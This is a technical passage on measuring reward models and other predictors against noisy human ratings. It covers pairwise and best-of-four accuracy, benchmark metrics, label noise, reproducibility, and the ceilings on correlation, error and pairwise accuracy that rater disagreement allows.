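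Another approach is to treat a tie as an answer that a model can get right. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, propose this for automatic scores of translation quality:

$$\text{accuracy with ties} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

As in Kendall's tau-b, $C$ and $D$ count the pairs that the human and the model put in the same order and in opposite orders, and $T_h$ and $T_m$ count the pairs that only the human or only the model tied. $T_{hm}$ counts the pairs that both tied. A model with finely graded scores would never get credit for a tie, so the researchers add a calibration step that treats score gaps below a threshold as ties.

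Suppose people call 30 of 100 pairs a tie, and a model orders 50 of the other 70 correctly. Its accuracy is 71% excluding ties and 50% including them. If a threshold for predicting ties correctly identifies 18 of the human ties but also turns 8 correct orderings into ties, accuracy including ties rises to 60%.

Some datasets record how strong each preference is, with labels such as "significantly better" or "slightly better". Reducing these labels to a binary choice discards that information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trains reward models to predict the label itself, and reports that about 85% of predictions fall within one level of the human's label. That figure isn't comparable with a pairwise accuracy of 85%, because predicting "about equal" for a pair the person labelled "negligibly better" counts as within one level but wouldn't count as a correct pairwise prediction.

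### Choosing the best of four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pair with a choice among four answers. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, one answer is right and three are wrong. The reward model is counted as correct only if it gives the right answer the highest score, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Models that did well on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs, score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

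We would expect this format to produce a lower score even if the answers were no harder to tell apart, because the right answer has to score higher than three wrong answers instead of one. If the three comparisons were independent, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy would get all three right 34% of the time. They aren't independent, because all three involve the same right answer, and a high score for it helps in each. The table shows how pairwise accuracy relates to accuracy with four answers if the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread.

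| Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on best of four |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 70% | 47% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 78% |

Real models come close to this. Zhou and Li measured accuracy on pairs and on best of four using the same sets of four answers. Their best conventional reward model got 70.0% on pairs and 49.2% on best of four. By the same calculation, 84% on best of four corresponds to about 93% on pairs.

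Correcting for chance doesn't make accuracy on pairs comparable with accuracy on best of four. A model that scores 70% on pairs is 40% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, but the same model's 47% on best of four is only 29% of the way.

The labels differ as well as the format. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can recognise an objectively better answer. In one of its six domains, for example, a program checks whether each answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u". Frick and colleagues use pairs that ordinary users voted on, and those users may be careless or have unusual tastes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public reward model, scored 75.8% on RewardBench 2 and 56.6% on the users' votes, even though guessing would score much higher on the votes than on RewardBench 2.

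The Ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. A model that scores "red" at 3.0, "green" at 2.6 and a wrong answer at 1.0 passes both tests. If it scored "green" at 1.5, it would pass only the first, because the gap between "red" and "green" would be 1.5 and the gap between "green" and the wrong answer would be 0.5.

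### The Preference Proxy Evaluations dataset

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The pairs cover 20 language models and 6,120 voters, who wrote in more than 121 languages.

The second part contains 2,555 prompts from existing tests of general knowledge, maths, science, coding and following instructions. Each prompt has 32 answers sampled from the same language model, and an automatic check marks each one right or wrong. Nobody rated these answers. Frick and colleagues assume that expert readers would always prefer a right answer to a wrong one.

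For the human votes, PPE reports pairwise accuracy and several measures that compare the 20 language models instead of individual answers. A reward model's choices and the human votes each produce a table of win rates, which shows how often each language model beats each of the others. Row-wise Pearson correlation compares the two tables one row at a time, so it measures whether each language model tends to have its higher and lower win rates against the same opponents in both tables.

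*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents two other measures, which take account of sampling error. Both use a confidence interval for each language model's score, computed by repeatedly resampling the comparisons. Separability is the share of pairs of language models whose intervals don't overlap. It measures how decisively a reward model ranks the language models, whether or not the ranking is right. Confidence agreement compares that ranking with the human one. A pair counts as +1 if both rankings separate the two language models confidently and in the same order, −1 if both separate them confidently but in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking can't separate them confidently.

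By that definition, average agreement over all pairs can't exceed separability, because every pair that a reward model fails to separate scores zero. Yet Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate reward model in PPE, has a confidence agreement of 93.9% and a separability of 84.7%. The published agreement figures are all whole multiples of 1/132, although 20 language models form 190 pairs, so the average probably covers only the 132 pairs that the human votes separate.

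| Reward model | Accuracy | Row-wise Pearson | Separability | Confidence agreement | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 80.7 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8 | 32.0 | 76.3 | 35.6 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 87.9 | 95.5 |

NaiveVerbosityModel picks the longer answer. It is more accurate than the Skywork model on individual pairs, but it ranks the language models badly, presumably because it places the long-winded ones too high. Its ranking still separates the models quite clearly, with a separability of 76.3%. The Skywork model is only slightly better than guessing on single pairs, but each language model appears in about 1,600 of them, so the mistakes largely cancel out. The Skywork ranking has a Spearman correlation of 95.5 (out of 100) with the human one. A later section discusses whether accuracy or ranking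 matters more for training a chatbot.

For the answers marked right or wrong, one measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC). For a single prompt, this equals pairwise accuracy over every pair of a right and a wrong answer, with half credit for ties. If 12 of the 32 answers are right, there are 12 × 20 = 240 such pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before computing the AUC, Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, so that prompts with high scores overall don't dominate.

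PPE also includes a best-of-K curve, which shows how often the reward model's highest-scored answer out of K samples is correct as K rises from 1 to 32. A good reward model gets more accurate as K rises, but a poor one's accuracy can rise and then fall, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong answer that it scores very highly.

### What accuracy leaves out

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer the model scores higher. A pair counts as correct whether the preferred answer scores 0.01 higher or 5 higher, so two reward models can have equal accuracy even if one separates good answers from bad ones widely and the other barely separates them.

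Wu shows that label noise can affect a reward model's accuracy and its average margin (the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's) differently. He trained two models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. The smaller model, DeBERTa, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels swapped and fell to chance at 50%, while its average margin shrank steadily. By Wu's fitted curves, DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and the margin of the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, halved at 32.6%.

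Most of this follows from the arithmetic of random swaps. If people prefer A to B with probability $p$, and a fraction $s$ of labels are swapped, the label favours A with probability

$$p' = s + (1-2s)\,p$$

If $p$ is 90%, $p'$ is 82% when a tenth of the labels are wrong and 66% when three tenths are. A is still the favourite in both cases, so a model that learned these probabilities perfectly would make the same choices as before. The preference disappears only when half the labels are wrong. But the score gap the model learns is the logarithm of the odds, which falls from 2.2 to 1.5 and then to 0.7. A smaller margin therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model picks worse answers.

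Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is too strong. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%. Swapping 50% reduced its accuracy to chance, so the 4.5-point loss at 30% is about a quarter of the accuracy it had above chance.

Small changes in accuracy can also hide larger changes in the model's choices. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model chose differently from the clean model on 11.3% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened without the swaps, because two models trained on the same clean labels also disagree on some pairs.

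The effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing the pairs with either the largest or the smallest margins. Swapping the large-margin pairs left the margin largely intact, but swapping the small-margin pairs nearly eliminated it. Careless raters are more likely to make mistakes on small-margin pairs, so random swaps may understate the damage from real errors.

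Reporting the average margin alongside accuracy would reveal some of this, but margins from different models aren't directly comparable. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten multiplies its margin by ten and leaves its accuracy unchanged. Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of the scores removes this problem.

### Reproducing a published figure

A reward model's accuracy often changes between runs on the same pairs. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who got 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% from one model by changing only the batch size, the number of texts the computer processes at once.

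The test set had 985 pairs, so about 50 predictions changed. This model's predictions were unusually easy to reverse because its scores for preferred and rejected answers differed by less than 0.1 on average, while the scores had a standard deviation of about 3.2. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny numerical error can reverse their order.

Several faults can cause such errors:

- Some models process batches incorrectly. One DeBERTa model gave five identical texts in a single batch scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74.
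- The software may cut off the end of a long text, including the marker at which the model is supposed to output its score.
- The chat template, which marks where the user's and the chatbot's turns begin, may not match the one used in training.
- Many public reward models have the wrong number of outputs, which leaves it unclear which one is the score.

A strong model's accuracy still varied with batch size, at 76.4%, 77.1% or 77.6%, after the RewardBench team changed how the software cut long texts and padded short ones to equal length. The case study concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable on most results. A published lead of one point may therefore come from the software settings.

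Sampling error is often larger still. With 985 pairs and an accuracy of 76%, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.7 points either way. RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions, and a model that gets half of them right has an interval of nearly 8 points either way.

### How benchmarks report scores in 2026

Recent papers usually break accuracy down by subject. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports RewardBench accuracy separately for ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. It averages each subject's accuracy across difficulty levels for RM-Bench, a test in which the worse answer may be more polished.

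Benchmarks with more than two answers per prompt often report several kinds of accuracy. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgments of long research reports, has 160 pairs of reports, plus sets of three and four. For the larger sets, it gives how often the model picks the best report and how often it gets the whole order right. A random guess at the order is right one time in six with three reports and one time in 24 with four, so each figure should be reported with its own chance level.

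Zhou and Li also measure consistency by wording each request in three ways and counting how often a model ranks the four answers identically all three times. Qwen3-235B, a large language model that ranked all four answers at once, had an accuracy of 69.8% on pairs, almost the same as the 70.0% of the best conventional reward model. But Qwen3-235B's rankings were consistent only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the reward model. Random rankings would be consistent about 0.2% of the time.

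Many leaderboards then average the subjects into one number, and the choice of weights can change the ranking. RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight, although one has 495 prompts and another has 102. With equal weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 79.5% to 78.4%. If every prompt counted equally, the Skywork model would win by 84.4% to 80.4%.

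## The best score that noisy ratings allow

No predictor can get a perfect score when raters disagree, so it helps to know the best possible score, or ceiling. The ceiling is the value a statistic would reach on a given set of ratings if the predictor knew every true score or, for pairs of answers, the share of people who prefer each one. Researchers can often estimate it from the ratings alone, before they train a model.

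### The ceiling on a correlation

Suppose $k$ people rate each item, and a researcher correlates a predictor's output with the mean of their ratings. Each mean is the item's true score plus the average of $k$ pieces of noise. If the noise in different ratings is independent, averaging divides its variance by $k$, and the variance of the means across items is

$$\sigma_Y^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

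Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the noise in one rating. The reliability of the mean rating, $\rho_k$, is the share of its variance that comes from the true scores, $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_Y^2$.

A perfect predictor outputs the true score $T$. The noise averages to zero for every item, so it is uncorrelated with $T$, and the covariance between $T$ and the mean rating $Y$ is simply $\sigma_T^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the ceiling:

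$$\text{Corr}(T,Y) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho_k}$$

No predictor that sees only the item can have an expected correlation with the ratings above $\sqrt{\rho_k}$, because that correlation equals $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ times the predictor's correlation with the true scores, which can't exceed 1.

The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with noisy ratings is the square root of their reliability, so this ceiling is higher than the reliability itself. The three law reviewers in BenGER had a reliability of 0.84, so a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.92 with their average mark.

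The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a mean of $k$ ratings from the reliability of one:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

If one rating has a reliability of 0.40, the mean of four has a reliability of $1.6/2.2 = 0.73$, and the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.85.

| Ratings per item | Reliability of the mean | Ceiling on the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
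| 4 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A correlation of 0.60 would be close to the best possible score if each item had one rating, but far below it if each item had ten.

In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 people how strongly properties such as colour or pleasantness applied to particular words. For words shown without a sentence, one rating had a reliability of 0.40 and the mean of eight had 0.84, as the formula predicts. The ceiling on a model's score was 0.92, and the language models they tested reached 0.73.

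Averaging enough ratings raises the ceiling almost to 1. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a single rating of a language learner's fluency had a reliability of 0.37, while the mean of 80 ratings had a reliability of 0.98, which puts the ceiling at 0.99.

### Estimating reliability

Researchers can't observe true scores, so they estimate reliability from how well ratings agree. Two people's ratings of the same item share only its true score, so their covariance is $\sigma_T^2$. If both ratings are equally noisy, their correlation is $\rho_1$, the reliability of one rating. A perfect predictor adds no noise, so the ceiling on a model's correlation with one rating is $\sqrt{\rho_1}$.

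The intraclass correlation (ICC) can be used to estimate the ceiling when there are more than two raters, but the version has to match how the researchers assigned raters. If different people rate different items, differences in their strictness count as noise, and ICC(3,k) would make the ceiling too high because it ignores those differences. If the same people rate every item, differences in strictness don't affect the correlation, so ICC(3,k) is the right choice.

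Another method is to split the raters in half. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They randomly divided the 25 raters into groups of 12 and 13, correlated the groups' mean ratings, and averaged the correlations over 20 such splits. That average is the reliability of about half the raters, so they applied Spearman-Brown to estimate the reliability of all 25, then took the square root to get the ceiling. If the halves correlated at 0.80, the full set would have a reliability of 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.94. Using the uncorrected 0.80 as the ceiling would make a model with a correlation of 0.82 appear to exceed it.

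Essay-scoring researchers have often made a similar mistake by treating the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between two examiners as the limit for a model. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that the ceiling on QWK is also approximately $\sqrt{\rho_k}$, provided the predictions have the same mean and spread as the ratings. In the paper's simulations, two examiners marked 1,000 essays from 0 to 10, and the target was their rounded average. When the noise in each mark had a standard deviation of 2 points, the examiners' QWK with each other was 0.68, but a predictor given the true scores got 0.89 against their average. With 3 points of noise the figures were 0.48 and 0.80, so the examiners' agreement understates what a model could achieve by more when their marks are noisier.

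The estimated ceilings in those two simulations were 0.90 and 0.81, slightly above what the true scores achieved. True scores vary less than noisy ratings, and QWK penalises a difference in spread. A model that predicted the true scores perfectly would have to spread its predictions more widely to reach the ceiling, which would increase its squared error.

### Rho-Perfect

The formulas so far assume that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of noise. Few large datasets meet either condition. A popular film may have hundreds of ratings and an obscure one only five, and people may agree about a dull film but not about a strange one. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling without these assumptions.

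It starts from the same idea. The perfect predictor gives each item its expected mean rating, and its correlation with the observed means is the square root of its variance divided by theirs. The law of total variance splits the variance of the observed means into the perfect predictor's variance and the average noise variance, so subtracting the noise leaves the part that is needed. In practice there are five steps:

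1. Compute each item's mean rating, $y_i$, from its $m_i$ ratings.
2. Compute the variance of these means across items.
3. For each item, compute the sample variance of its ratings, $s_i^2$, and divide by $m_i$. This estimates the noise variance in that item's mean.
4. Average these noise variances over the $n$ items and subtract the result from the variance in step 2.
5. Divide what remains by the variance in step 2 and take the square root.

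$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(y)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{\text{Var}(y)}}$$

If the means have a variance of 0.50 and the average noise variance is 0.10, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.40/0.50} = 0.89$. An item whose ratings have a variance of 1 has a noise variance of 0.25 if it has four ratings and 0.01 if it has a hundred. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

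A direct test would need a perfect predictor, so Cumlin tested a consequence of the formula. If two groups of similar people rated the same items, the correlation between their mean ratings should equal rho-Perfect squared. He knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he split existing datasets in half, dividing either the raters or each item's ratings. He estimated rho-Perfect from one half and compared its square with the actual correlation between the halves.

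| Dataset | Raters divided: predicted | Actual | Ratings divided: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality, 8 ratings per clip) | 0.798 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| MovieLens (films, 5 to 583 ratings each) | 0.734 | 0.728 | 0.710 | 0.701 |
| SOMOS (speech quality, about 18 ratings per clip) | 0.258 | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| MERP (emotional intensity of 60 songs) | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.478 | 0.502 |

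The predictions are close, except for SOMOS when the raters are divided. SOMOS is also the noisiest dataset. Half of its ratings, taken together, have a reliability of about 0.28, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.44 for the full set. Even with about 18 ratings per clip, a perfect predictor would therefore reach a correlation of only 0.66.

This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but weaker evidence that a new study would give the same result, because both halves come from one study, with the same instructions and kind of rater. Cumlin also reports that noise in the two halves was uncorrelated, with covariances below $10^{-18}$. Real data would show some covariance by chance, so a figure that small probably results from how he calculated it.

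He also compared rho-Perfect squared with two older measures. On MovieLens, where the number of ratings varies widely, ICC(2,k) gave a reliability of 0.90, although the halves correlated at only 0.73. The other measure correlates the mean ratings of a random half of the raters with those of the full group. On SOMOS it gave 0.72, while separate halves correlated at 0.30. Because the full group includes the half, the same ratings count towards both means, and the measure would give about 0.71 even if every rating were pure noise.

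### Using a ceiling to interpret a score

Cumlin applied rho-Perfect to DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how good a speech recording will sound to people. The test set had 2,500 clips with five ratings each.

| Clips | DNSMOS Pro's correlation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 |
| Bandpass filtered (some frequencies removed) | 0.934 | 0.969 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 |

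The model's correlation is 55% lower on clips with bursty distortions than on the full set. Noise in the ratings explains only part of this drop, since the ceiling is just 27% lower on those clips. The rest could be because the model makes larger errors on them, or only because the clips sound more alike.

Noise in the ratings sometimes explains little of a model's low score. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted how safe streets in northern England would look to people. Their model's predictions had a correlation of 0.262 with 3,669 local ratings of 494 images. If each image had been rated only once, the highest correlation the noise allowed would have been about 0.37, and the model would have looked respectable. With an average of seven ratings per image, they estimated that limit at 0.737, so less noisy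 ratings alone could not make the model's correlation high.

A measured correlation can also exceed the estimated ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) points out that sampling noise can cause this in a finite dataset. Another possible cause is a predictor that uses information about who rated each item. The ceiling treats every difference between raters as noise, but such a predictor can account for some of those differences, for example by predicting a higher score for an item rated by three generous people.

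Another risk is using the same ratings to estimate the ceiling and to score the model, because chance differences in who rated which item then affect both. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's raters into two groups, one for the ceiling and one for the evaluation. Under this method, if a model still beats the ceiling by more than the confidence interval allows, the result counts as a sign of an error, such as leaked test labels, rather than superhuman performance.

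### The floor on squared error

Rater noise also sets a lower limit on error. A predictor that outputs every true score misses each mean rating by exactly the noise in that mean, so its average squared error is

$$\text{MSE}_{\min} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k} = \sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho_k)$$

The lowest possible RMSE is the square root of this, and the highest possible R-squared is $\rho_k$ itself.

Researchers who build recommender systems call this floor the magic barrier. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines it as the expected squared error of the best possible algorithm, and estimates it by asking users of a film site to give their opinions again on films they had already rated. The difference between two ratings contains the noise from both, so half the average squared difference estimates the noise variance. If 40% of second ratings differ from the first by one star and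 5% differ by two, the average squared difference is $0.40 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.60$. The barrier is then 0.30, or an RMSE of 0.55 stars. People who remember their first rating may repeat it, which would make this estimate too low.

The lowest possible error depends on what the system predicts. A film recommender predicts one person's rating, so it can learn differences in taste between people, and only that person's own inconsistency is noise. If a system predicts the same score for everybody, differences in taste also count as noise, so the lowest possible error is higher.

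Unlike the correlation ceiling, the floor doesn't depend on how much the items differ, so it stays the same on a narrower set of films if their ratings are equally noisy.

### The ceiling on pairwise accuracy

When people choose between two answers, the best prediction is the answer that most people prefer. Let $q_i$ be the share of the population that prefers the more popular answer in pair $i$, so $q_i$ is at least 1/2. If the test label is one new person's choice, this prediction is right with probability $q_i$, and the highest expected accuracy is the average of $q_i$ over all pairs.

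Researchers usually report how often two raters agree, which is a different quantity. Two randomly chosen people agree if both choose the more popular answer or both choose the other, so they agree with probability $q_i^2+(1-q_i)^2$. Writing $q_i = \frac12 + d_i$ simplifies both quantities. The ceiling $C$ and the agreement rate $a$ are

$$C = \tfrac12 + \text{mean}(d_i) \qquad a = \tfrac12 + 2\,\text{mean}(d_i^2)$$

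The agreement rate therefore fixes the mean of $d_i^2$ but not the mean of $d_i$. The mean of $d_i$ can't exceed the square root of the mean of $d_i^2$, which gives an upper limit. Since $d_i$ is never more than 1/2, $d_i^2$ is never more than $d_i/2$, which gives a lower limit. Together,

$$a \;\le\; C \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\frac{a-\frac12}{2}}$$

If two people agree on 73% of pairs, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%, because a perfect predictor then gets all of the first group right and half of the second. It is 84% if every pair splits people 84 to 16, because a predictor that always sides with the majority is right 84% of the time.

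| Two raters agree on | Ceiling against one new label |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60% to 72% |
| 70% | 70% to 82% |
| 73% | 73% to 84% |
| 80% | 80% to 89% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% |

A perfect predictor always gives the majority rating. Two raters agree with each other no more often than that predictor agrees with a rater, because either of them may hold the minority view. Inter-rater agreement is therefore the lowest value that the best possible score could have, and a model that exceeds it isn't necessarily remarkable.

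### Published agreement and accuracy figures

InstructGPT's figures from 2022 don't show whether its reward model had reached the human limit, though people still cite them as a sign that reward models had. Its labellers agreed on 72.6% of pairs, so the best possible accuracy was between 73% and 84%. The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% could have been close to the best possible or 11 points below it. In the 2026 study of research reports, experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, so the best possible accuracy there is between 71% and 83%.

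For many benchmarks, even this range is unavailable. Each pair in the human half of Preference Proxy Evaluations has a vote from only one person, so nobody can tell how often two voters would have agreed. The best reward model's accuracy of 66.6% might be close to the limit or far below it. If a benchmark's labels come from a program that checks the answers, the limit is near 100%, so scores on it aren't comparable with scores on human votes.

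Calculating a single figure for the ceiling requires an assumption about how disagreement is distributed. In *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark of AI travel planning, three travel specialists compared each of 1,468 pairs of plans, choosing one plan or rejecting both. Two specialists agreed 71.7% of the time. The researchers assumed that every specialist identifies the right option with the same probability on every pair, and calculated that this probability was 83.9%. With two options instead of three, their formula becomes the upper limit above, so that limit also assumes that disagreement is spread evenly.

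*TripScore* checked the assumption by predicting how often all three specialists would agree. The prediction was 59.4%, and the actual figure was 59.0%. But if the specialists were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would all agree between 58% and 62% of the time, depending on whether they chose between two options or three. The check therefore can't rule out that the disagreement was concentrated in some pairs, and the ceiling could be as low as 71.7%. The paper's scoring system agreed with the specialists about 60% of the time, so it had room to improve even if the lower ceiling is correct.

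Several votes on each pair can narrow the range. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs. The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1%, and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Two designers chosen at random from a panel would therefore agree on 57.6% of pairs, and the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting one new designer's choices is between 58% and 70%.

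If every pair split designers 70 to 30, about 17% of panels would be unanimous, 39% would split 4–1 and 44% would split 3–2. If designers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the others, those shares would be 21%, 27% and 53%. The actual votes are closer to the first pattern, so the ceiling is probably near the top of the range.

Zhu and colleagues instead use a ceiling of 74.1%, the average share of a panel on the winning side. This figure counts each designer's own vote in the majority that the designer is supposed to match. Five people tossing coins would average 68.75% on the same measure. The trained model's 61.1% is therefore closer to what a designer could achieve than the comparison with 74.1% suggests.

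They calculate a second limit of 76.7% by assuming that a perfect predictor would get every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right but only half of the 3–2 pairs. They treat any accuracy above 78% as suspicious. But a 3–2 vote is still some evidence of what most designers prefer. If every pair split designers 70 to 30, a perfect predictor would match the panel on about 70% of the 3–2 pairs and 84% of all pairs. Their rule would treat that accuracy as suspicious even though it was valid.

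### The Artificial Hivemind result

A ceiling matters most when researchers compare a model's scores on easy and difficult items. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They correlated the mean ratings with scores from reward models, LLM judges and ordinary language models. The correlations fell when they kept only answers of similar quality, and fell again when they kept only those that people disagreed about most. They conclude that models are worse at matching human ratings on such answers, and suggest this is because developers train models mostly on clearer cases.

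Both selections would lower the correlations even if the models made the same errors as before. To find answers of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues removed those with unusually high or low ratings. Narrowing the range of ratings in this way changes a correlation $r$ to about

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the mean ratings after the selection divided by the standard deviation before it. The formula assumes that the model's scores are related to the ratings in the same way throughout the range. If the mean ratings are roughly normally distributed, the strictest filter would keep 82% of the answers and make $u$ about 0.69. The real filter kept 80%. The last column of the table shows the correlation this predicts for a model that hasn't become any worse.

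| Model | All answers | Similar quality | Expected from narrowing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o as judge (overall quality) | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

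The six reward models' average correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.21, and narrowing alone would have reduced it to about 0.24. By this estimate, any model with the same correlation on the full set would have had roughly four-fifths of the drop. The remaining 0.02 or 0.03 is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.04 in one of these correlations. The estimate is approximate because the published figures are Spearman correlations and the formula is for Pearson's.

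The lower ceiling explains little of this drop. By the same formula, a perfect predictor with a correlation of 0.93 on all the answers would have a correlation of 0.87 on those of similar quality. Narrowing the range lowers a weak predictor's correlation much more, because its errors are already large compared with the differences between answers.

The best score the ratings allow is probably much lower still for the most contested answers. Jiang and colleagues selected the answers whose 25 ratings were most widely spread over the five-point scale, and a wider spread usually makes the mean noisier. It also limits the range of the means, because an answer can't average close to 5 unless most people give it a 5.

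Suppose that across all the answers, true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and single ratings have a noise variance of 1. With 25 ratings per answer, the ceiling on a model's correlation is 0.93. If the contested answers have twice the noise variance and half the spread in true scores, their ceiling is 0.66. A model with a correlation of 0.40 on the full set would drop to about 0.15 on the contested answers, even if its errors were the same size. These numbers are invented, but they show that the correlation could fall steeply without the model getting worse.

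The contested subsets are also small, ranging from about 120 answers (the top 16%) down to 15 (the top 2%). With 15 answers, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.27, so we can learn very little about the models from the smallest subsets.

The dataset is unusually well suited to separating these explanations because it has 25 ratings per answer. Researchers could use half the raters to choose the contested answers and the other half to compute rho-Perfect and score the models. They could also fit a line on the full set that converts each model's scores into rating points. They would then compare the squared error of the converted scores on contested and uncontested answers, after subtracting each group's noise variance. If the models handle contested answers worse, the remaining error should be larger for the contested group.

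## Correcting a score for rater noise

A ceiling is the score a perfect predictor would get on noisy ratings. Researchers can also estimate the score their own predictor would get if the ratings had no noise. The methods for this come mostly from educational testing, where companies have to decide whether a predictor is good enough to mark real exams.

### Pass marks in essay scoring

Many testing programmes use three rules of thumb from a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe them:

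- The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or correlation between the predictor's scores and human ratings should be at least 0.70.
- That figure should be less than 0.10 below the same figure for two human raters. Researchers call this drop "degradation".
- The standardised mean difference should be less than 0.15. This is the gap between the predictor's mean score and the human mean, divided by the standard deviation of the human ratings.

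The reasoning behind 0.70 is that its square is about a half, so the predictor accounts for roughly half the variance in the ratings.

Testing agencies still rely on measures like these. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), the state used automated scoring on 9.7 million answers to reading and writing tests, and people re-marked about 28% of them. The agency judged the automated scoring by exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and standardised mean difference, and compared the agreement between automated and human scores with the agreement between two human raters.

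Subtracting one agreement figure from another looks like a way to allow for noisy raters, but it doesn't work. Suppose two equally noisy raters correlate at $\rho_1$, which is the reliability of one rating. If the predictor's correlation with the true scores is $c$, its expected correlation with one rater is $c\sqrt{\rho_1}$, so

$$\text{drop} = \rho_1 - c\sqrt{\rho_1}$$

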